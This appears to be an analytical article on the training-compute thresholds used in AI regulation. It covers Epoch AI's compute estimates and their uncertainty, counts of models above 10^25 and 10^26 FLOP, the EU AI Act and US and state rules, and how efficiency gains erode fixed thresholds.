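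The choice of reference model matters more than such details. Nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off if the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do if it is OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this legal and political decision to the regulator, and they note that by July 2025 a newer model such as o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference.

An index like this avoids most of the problems with inferring ability from compute, because it measures the finished model directly. But developers can estimate compute before training begins, whereas they can't get a capability score until there is a model to test. They could also make a model do badly on purpose to stay below the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, and they recommend using the regulator's own result if it is substantially higher than the developer's.

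## How far the public record of training compute reaches

To plot a model on a chart of ability against compute, a forecaster needs its test score and its training compute. Anyone with access to a model can test it, but many developers keep training compute secret. A forecaster can therefore easily confuse the largest model anyone has trained with the largest whose training compute outsiders know, or with the largest in the data used to fit a particular curve.

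The main public record comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The largest training run it knows of was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one.

| Limit | Training compute (FLOP) | Date | Orders of magnitude from 10^25 | Orders of magnitude from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
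| Largest model trained | unknown, at least 5 × 10^26 if the Grok 4 estimate is right | September 2026 | at least 1.7 above | at least 0.7 above |
| Largest with a public estimate (Grok 4) | about 5 × 10^26 | July 2025 | 1.7 above | 0.7 above |
| Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer published a total | 3.8 × 10^25 | July 2024 | 0.6 above | 0.4 below |
| Largest with known compute in Ruan and colleagues' data | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2024 | 0.2 below | 1.2 below |
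| Largest in Krajewski and colleagues' experiments | 4 × 10^22 | 2025 | 2.4 below | 3.4 below |

Grok 4 used about 12,500 times as much compute as the largest model in the last row, but it does not extend that row's curve because xAI used a different recipe.

### Estimates from hardware and from model size

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare the two main ways of estimating training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre. (Heim, one of the co-authors, had written the similarly titled 2024 study with Koessler.)

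The hardware method is the one in the European Commission's guidelines. It depends on utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations have to finish before others can start. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 30% to 50% for large training runs.

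OpenAI has not published GPT-4's chip count, training time or utilisation, so its training compute has to be estimated. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed for 95 days, those chips would perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 corresponds to a utilisation of about 33%. With 90 to 100 days of training and a utilisation of 20% to 60%, the total would be between 1.2 and 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the leak is right, GPT-4 was above the EU threshold and below the American one at any utilisation in that range.

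The hardware method also requires knowing the number format, because halving the bits per number can roughly double the operations a chip performs per second. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, reported a week of training on a single chip but not the format, and Epoch AI notes that the missing format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

The other method, the 6ND formula, gives an estimate for Llama 3.1 405B about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more detailed calculation that accounts for long training texts. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from the hardware and 6ND methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

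Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, because developers know their own utilisation and would not have to reveal their model's design.

For closed models, the inputs to compute estimates are often unreliable. Epoch AI labels its records "Confident" if they should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within about 30. It uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware details are second-hand. If the label is taken literally, GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both legal thresholds.

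Errors of this size also flatten a fitted curve. In the invented example from earlier, seven models between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP gain 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If each compute figure had an independent random error of the size Epoch AI calls "Likely", the fitted slope would fall to about 9 points on average. The errors spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores, so compute would seem to raise scores by less than it does.

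### Compute inferred from scores

When a developer reveals too little for either method, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the new model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. To allow for better training methods, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

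Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest model in the published tests was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so these tests do not show how accurate the method is above 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
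| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The estimate for Qwen2.5 72B falls on the wrong side of the EU threshold. A separate check that hid the whole Llama 3 family produced the same error for the 70-billion-parameter model, which used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. The method overestimates the compute of models that learn more from their compute than the reference models do. Epoch AI did not apply it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering, or to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out too long after the reference models.

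These estimates can help a regulator decide which developers to ask for records, but using them to study how scores depend on compute would be circular. If a model used 10^25 FLOP but, thanks to better data, gets the score that the curve predicts for 10^26, the method estimates its compute as 10^26 and so places it exactly on the curve. With a single benchmark, every model whose compute is estimated from the curve will lie on it, however much compute the model actually used.

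In the invented example, the seven models scatter by about 3 points around the line, and the 95% interval for a forecast at 10^26 FLOP is ±13 points. If we add seven models with unknown compute and read their compute off the line at the same seven levels, the line does not move, but the apparent scatter falls to 1.9 points and the interval to ±6. The forecast looks twice as precise even though the added models contain no new information about the effect of compute.

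Epoch AI warns researchers to leave such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and they can do this by filtering on the database's field for estimation method. The filter may not fully solve the problem, because a speculative estimate may also come from the compute of other models with similar capabilities, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. A forecaster should therefore check the notes on each large model before fitting a curve.

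### How many models are above 10^25

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The data are from about mid-2025, though the count is often quoted as current. Grok 4 is missing, and Epoch AI was still showing the same list in November 2026.

Only 25 of the 33 models have a compute figure. The other eight, which include o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are on the list because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch AI calls nine of the 25 figures high-precision. At least seven others appear to come mainly from benchmark scores, and some come from remarks about cost. For example, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comments, which suggested that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

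Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it. If all 22 were above it, the count would be 55, before adding newer models.

The count could also miss large models that performed badly. Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from companies known to have enough hardware, but it looked for lesser-known developers' models mainly among high scorers on leaderboards. Omitting poor performers would make large training runs look more reliably successful than they are.

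Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as those that set a record or have many citations. Of at least 324 known models above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 qualified. The gap should be smaller near the frontier, where most models attract attention. The analysis also counts separate training runs rather than products, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Counting every deployed variant, as a law might, would raise both current and projected counts.

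It is not entirely clear whether the compute total in Epoch AI's database includes fine-tuning. Epoch AI describes a separate column for fine-tuning compute, while Our World in Data, which republishes the database, describes the total as pre-training plus fine-tuning. As with the legal total, the difference matters more as post-training compute grows.

### Models above 10^26

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Its figure in the list of 33 is 4.6 × 10^26. The only other model on that list with a figure above the American threshold is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. That figure is speculative, and Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Claude Opus 4 may have been below the threshold.

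The Grok 4 figure is supported by a hardware estimate from Epoch AI, which started from what it knew about Grok 3's training, assumed how much xAI had scaled it up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit format, so the total at full speed would be 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The published 5 × 10^26 implies a utilisation of about 56%, near the top of the usual range. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the total would be between 2.7 and 4.4 × 10^26. xAI might have used a faster number format for part of the run, which would make the published figure easier to reach.

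All of these values are well above 10^26, so Grok 4 very likely passed the American threshold. It is much less certain that Grok 4 used more compute than Grok 3, because Epoch AI's figures for the two models differ by less than 10%. The Grok 4 estimate also rests largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI cautions are often vague.

There seems to be no public compute estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, so the 6ND formula can't be used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Lü Qian (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet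 Yicai, describes Astra as OpenAI's largest training project so far.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that training lasted 90 to 120 days, but gives no source. If that is right and all 100,000 chips ran throughout, the run used 216 to 288 million chip-hours, about as many as Grok 4. OpenAI used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Even if they were no faster than H100s and achieved only 20% of peak speed, 90 days of training would take about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Astra is probably above both thresholds, and it may have used more compute than Grok 4. But the estimate is too rough to place Astra on a scaling curve, because it relies on a round number of chips and an unsourced duration.

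Epoch AI's more recent publications do not fill the gap. None of the ten items listed in its *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 announces a compute estimate for a 2026 model or a new count of models above a threshold. An undated Epoch AI summary page, which links to its July 2026 survey data, still names Grok 4 as the largest known run.

Developers have had enough hardware for larger runs for some time. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre in December 2025 could perform more than twenty such runs a month. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is over 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so the data centre could have exceeded Grok 4's total in two months. This shows only that a larger run was possible, since developers also need their chips for experiments and for answering users.

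### Better models with less training compute

A model may outperform its predecessor despite using less training compute, so better performance can be a misleading guide to a model's undisclosed compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding.

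This happened because OpenAI changed how it divided its compute between pre-training and post-training. Post-training had been a very small share of the total, but new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training unusually productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance after $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

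OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, post-training data and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

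No one outside OpenAI knows the exact totals, and Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. Its list of 33 models puts the training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP cost $490 million, and at that price the $200 million estimated for GPT-4.5 would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The second figure is about three times the first, and the two fall on opposite sides of the American threshold.

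Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI, while the very largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The models with the most compute were often not the best. Transformer reports that observers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some suspected xAI of relying on scale without matching other companies' improvements in method.

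Transformer also describes a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000. That would have tied up a large share of OpenAI's chips for months. The analyst did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027. Transformer's account relies on Josh You and on the same analysis of GPT-5, so it does not independently confirm Epoch AI's.

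Both accounts treated the pause in scaling as temporary. Post-training had grown so quickly that further increases would soon cost as much as more pre-training, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest training project fits that prediction. You's date of 2027 is harder to check. To reach 10^27 FLOP in 120 days, 100,000 chips would each have to average about 10^15 operations per second. That is the H100's theoretical peak, but newer chips may be able to average it.

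### The data left for fitting a curve

Few models remain once estimates that depend on scores or uncertain reports are removed. Epoch AI's list has nine high-precision figures. One is for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI made the estimate. Seven of the others lie between 1.0 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and each comes from a different developer. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, this range would account for a difference of only about 7 points. Two Meta models with almost equal compute, Llama 65B and Llama 3 8B, differed by 15 points on HumanEval because of changes in the recipe. The effect of compute among the seven models would therefore be hard to separate from the effects of their different recipes.

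The ninth figure is for Grok 3, the only one of the nine above 10^26. Grok 4, from the same developer, could be added, but its estimated compute is almost the same, so comparing the two would not reveal how steeply ability rises with scale. Developers with several large models may have better data. Outsiders can be fairly confident that models above both thresholds exist, but they have too few reliable compute figures to measure how much a further tenfold increase in compute improves ability in that range.

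## How the legal thresholds were chosen and where models stood then

Lawmakers chose both thresholds in late 2023, when outsiders had even fewer compute figures to work with. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, had probably been trained with more compute than any other model on the market.

| Model known by October 2023 | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
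| Llama 2, largest version | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8% | 0.8% |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% | 21% |

Regulators could test GPT-4 to learn what a model above 10^25 FLOP could do. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP as late as April 2024, so anyone who predicted in 2023 what such a model could do was extrapolating by at least 0.7 orders of magnitude from GPT-4. The gap was 1.6 orders of magnitude from PaLM, whose compute figure, unlike GPT-4's, does not depend on a leak.

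Models have since passed 10^26 as well, starting with Grok 3 in February 2025.

### What the EU presumes at 10^25

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even without such tests.

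A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and a provider that disagrees must make the case. The European Commission has to act for a model below that threshold to be classified this way, but such a model is not presumed harmless. The Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* notes that less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for example because they reach many people.

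The European Commission explains the Article 52 procedure in a page on its 2025 guidelines. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will pass it. Developers allocate chips well in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The provider can contest the classification in the same notification, arguing that the model cannot match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act allows such exemptions only "exceptionally".

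Scaling laws have a small legal role. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, providers may support their case with benchmark results and scaling laws. A provider that notifies the Commission before training ends has no final benchmark scores, so it can only offer a forecast. That forecast would be fairly reliable for training loss but much less reliable for a single benchmark score. It would also have to show that the model will fall short of the best models on the market, which may improve before its release.

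The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the legal category moves with the frontier, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was at the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it now, yet a model trained with that much compute is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A line at 10^25 on a forecaster's chart therefore marks roughly where the frontier was in 2023, and the law doesn't tie it to a fixed level of ability.

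The provider duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Smaller figures in the EU guidelines

The Act's systemic-risk rules apply only to models that count as general-purpose. The Act sets no compute figure for that status, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. A model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The working paper for the spring 2025 consultation had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick.

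The Commission explains how it got from the Act to 10^23 FLOP. A recital of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large training set as general-purpose, and the Commission regards 10^23 FLOP as typical for training a model of that size on a large dataset. By the 6ND formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, which is a very large dataset for a model of that size and slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At the earlier figure of 10^22, it would have needed only 1.7 trillion.

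The criterion is only a guide. A model above it does not count if it can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather, and a model below it may count if it can do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has high-impact capabilities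 and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

Slaughter and May, also a law firm, describes the rule as a way to catch modifications big enough to change a model significantly. Scaling curves give little support for setting the threshold at a third. A third more compute is only an eighth of an order of magnitude, which adds 1.5 points on the invented benchmark that rises 12 points per tenfold increase. But that calculation applies only to more of the same training, and fine-tuning can change what a model does with far less compute. The rule is easy to apply, and the Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold at present.

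### Executive Order 14110 and its 10^26

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. Unlike the EU threshold, this interim one created no presumption about a model's capabilities.

The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024), mentions both thresholds. At least one existing model was already above the biological threshold. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that its developers described in 2023, had 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula. No known general model had reached the order's general threshold.

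The order's third figure, for computing clusters, was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, the model threshold. The cluster figure may be why some accounts mistake the model threshold for a speed. An Associated Press story from September 2024, published as KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, gives it as 10^26 operations per second, which would take about a hundred billion H100 chips. Tulane University's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reproduces the story with the unit corrected to a total.

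President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Some accounts instead credit Executive Order 14179, an order on AI policy that Trump signed three days later, but in it he already refers to Biden's order as revoked and tells officials to review what agencies had done under it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of AI governance, lists Biden's order as revoked and the EU threshold as in force in September 2026.

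Grok 3 came out less than a month after the revocation. No model released before the order was revoked has a public estimate above 10^26, although companies also had to report training that was planned or under way.

### Where the 10^26 figure went next

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations remained in US export rules after the order itself ended. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion Framework, which required a licence to send many countries the parameters of closed models trained with at least that much compute. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

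SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, used the same figure but covered only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations and drops the cost condition. Its compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. From 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether lawmakers should update the definition of a covered model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

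| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | What exceeding it means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines, July 2025 | Model normally counts as general-purpose | In use, not binding |
| 10^23, mainly biological data | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developer reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | Law presumes high-impact capabilities | In force |
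| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developer reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| 10^26, and a cost of $100 million | California's SB 1047, 2024 | Developer has safety duties | Vetoed September 2024 |
| 10^26 | AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Exporter of a closed model may need a licence | Rescission announced May 2025 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | Developer has transparency duties | In force since January 2026 |
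| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Developer has safety and reporting duties | Takes effect January 2027 |

When Biden signed his executive order, its threshold of 10^26 operations was nearly five times the compute used to train GPT-4. California lawmakers copied that number into SB 53, but by the time Newsom signed the bill, Grok 3 and Grok 4 had both exceeded it by a factor of four or five, so it no longer separated existing models from future ones.

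### Reasons on record for the numbers

EU negotiators spent the autumn of 2023 arguing about whether to regulate all large models alike. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?* describes a meeting on 24 October at which they appeared to settle on stricter duties for only the most powerful models. They then needed a way to identify those models, and the Commission says in its questions and answers that the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced ones.

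In Recital 111 of the Act, lawmakers justified using compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time. They asked for "an initial threshold", which the Commission should adjust as methods and hardware improve and supplement with benchmarks. The recital does not contain the number, and neither it nor Article 51 includes a calculation that leads to 10^25 instead of, say, 5 × 10^24. Either threshold would have separated GPT-4 from PaLM in late 2023. Lawmakers may have chosen 10^25 simply because they preferred a round power of ten.

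Cost gives some idea of the practical difference between 10^25 and 10^26. In March 2024, Clark assumed that a developer would rent H100 chips at $2 an hour, use an 8-bit number format and achieve 40% of peak speed. Under those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $10.4 million at 10^25 and $104 million at 10^26. The Commission's estimate for 10^25 is higher, at tens of millions of euros. The number format probably explains part of the gap, since 16-bit training on the same chips would roughly double Clark's figure. Clark also counted only chip time.

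By this estimate, SB 1047's two conditions nearly coincided, because training a model with 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $100 million. As chips became cheaper, a developer could have passed 10^26 FLOP without meeting the cost condition.

Clark also predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. In early 2025, the Commission still wrote of "a handful of companies". Epoch AI's list from about the middle of that year includes models above 10^25 from at least seven developers, counting only its high-precision figures, so the prediction has held up fairly well.

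Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 without explanation. The people behind such rules told the Associated Press that the figure was an imperfect way to separate the best models of the day from the next generation. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, argued more specifically that developers had already tested the released models for highly hazardous abilities, and that a threshold of 10^26 exempted models that existing evidence showed to be incapable of critical harm.

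Wiener relies on tests of existing models, not a scaling law, and treats everything beyond those models as unknown. That is a reasonable basis for asking companies to report, but not for claiming that models become dangerous at 10^26. According to the same news story, some lawmakers and safety advocates did associate the figure with models that could help create weapons of mass destruction. In 2023 nobody had a model trained with that much compute on which to check this, and researchers' published projections of task performance ended far below that level.

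### Compute as an initial filter

The reasons for using compute at all are better documented. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that it was the most suitable measure then available for an initial filter, an easy way to pick out models for closer study. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the authorities and evaluate the model. The evaluation results, rather than the compute figure, would then help determine which safeguards the model needs.

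Supporters of compute thresholds point out that developers can estimate compute before they train a model, and outsiders can check the figure against hardware records. Compute is also hard to cut without losing capability, and it tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies. Other measures lack at least one of these advantages. Benchmark scores and user numbers, for instance, aren't known before training, and a parameter count doesn't include how much text the model will learn from.

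*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, prefers capability tests but accepts compute as the best numerical option for now. It warns that a compute threshold can catch too many models while missing large gains that took relatively little compute.

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research nonprofit, wrote in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, granted that the thresholds do not capture exactly what regulators want, but thought this a poor reason to have no rule. He called them the best available measure "by general consensus". The investor Ben Horowitz, who also objected to the thresholds, asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26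 operations.

Hooker's criticism is strongest against the exact numbers. The link between compute and average ability is well supported, but nobody has shown that risk changes at 10^25 or at 10^26. The accuracy of a threshold matters more when crossing it has heavier consequences. Fairly frequent errors are tolerable if a harmless model only faces some paperwork, but not if it is banned. Horowitz's example would be a serious objection to such a ban, but Biden's order only required a report. Accuracy matters more in the EU, where providers must assess and reduce risks as well as notify the Commission. The procedure for contesting the presumption corrects some errors, but only for models above the threshold.

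Regulators must still decide where to set a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds below, at and above the frontier, meaning the models trained with the most compute at the time. In late 2023, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have been below the frontier and would have covered PaLM as well as GPT-4. Regulators would have spent time on models whose abilities were already fairly well known, but they would have been less likely to miss a dangerous one. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was close to the frontier and covered GPT-4. The American threshold of 10^26 was above the frontier and covered no existing models, so it imposed no regulatory burden at the time. However, it would have missed dangerous abilities if they had appeared at 5 × 10^25.

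The EU wanted to cover the most advanced models, and the Biden administration wanted notice of the next generation. Both thresholds were sensible for those purposes given the frontier models of 2023, but to keep serving them, the thresholds would need to rise as training runs grow.

### The debate over revising 10^25

In the EU, Article 51(3) says the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act changes details of a law without a full legislative process, although the European Parliament or the member states in the Council can block it. Pinsent Masons reads the paragraph as a statutory duty. The Commission has written both that it "may" update the threshold, in its questions and answers, and that it "must" do so when necessary, on its page about the guidelines. Either way, the Commission is the first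 to judge whether a change is necessary.

Pressure to change the threshold grew in 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

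In two studies for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the compute threshold, and Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed measuring capabilities directly with their index. Regular reviews would make changes more predictable for developers, who plan training runs well in advance, but the Commission would still have to work out what the new number should be.

According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold by April 2026, although experts and governments had asked it to. Bertuzzi adds that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months.

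The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but the threshold in Article 51 is still 10^25. The Commission's online copy of the Act, which includes changes up to 27 July 2026 and marks amended passages, shows no amendment to that article.

If the threshold were raised to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, or most of the models on Epoch AI's list that have a compute figure. Grok 3 and Grok 4 would stay above the threshold, and GPT-4.5 could fall on either side. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so it could fall below the threshold too, which would be harder for the Commission to explain because GPT-5 was among the best models when it came out. The Commission could still place such a model in the systemic-risk class based on its measured capabilities, but it would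 have to justify that decision itself.

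## Whether a fixed compute figure keeps its meaning

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would bring it closer to today's largest training runs, but the new threshold would soon start to become outdated too. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training compute, and users can get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A forecaster who infers ability from a threshold assumes that a "10^25 model" is still about as capable as it was in 2023.

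### Effective compute

Researchers measure improvements in training methods and data by the compute they save. If a new recipe needs 10^24 FLOP to match what an old one achieved with 10^25, the efficiency gain is tenfold. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that effective compute is this gain multiplied by the model's actual training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP under the new recipe would have an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, because the old recipe would have needed that much to match it. Often nobody has trained a model with that much compute under the old recipe, so the effective compute figure is an extrapolation.

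In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that pre-training efficiency improved about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI lists a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for this estimate, recalculated with newer data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about 6 times a year. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, which gave each model a single capability score. They then assumed

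C = k log F + b

C is the capability score, F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the effect of more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. Because models in a family share a recipe, k was estimated within three families of Meta's Llama models, and the average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

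The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a gain of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, because when compute has a smaller effect, more of the progress is attributed to better methods. With statistical error included, the range across the families is 1 to 50 times a year. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in these families, has a training compute 0.6 orders of magnitude above the EU threshold and 0.4 below the American one.

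The table shows how much compute a developer would need in 2026 to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, if each rate held for three years.

| Gain per year | Origin of the figure | Compute needed in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no gain) | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | 10^25 |
| 3 times | Estimate from 2024 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 5 × 10^22 |
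| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10^22 |
| 50 times | High end of Ho and colleagues' range | 8 × 10^19 |

The last row is hard to believe. One A100 chip at full speed performs 8 × 10^19 operations in three days, and nobody has matched a 2023 frontier model with so little compute. A rate of 50 may describe a short period or a few models, but it can't have held for three years. Rates from 3 to 10 are more plausible, but the compute needed still differs by a factor of about 40 across that range.

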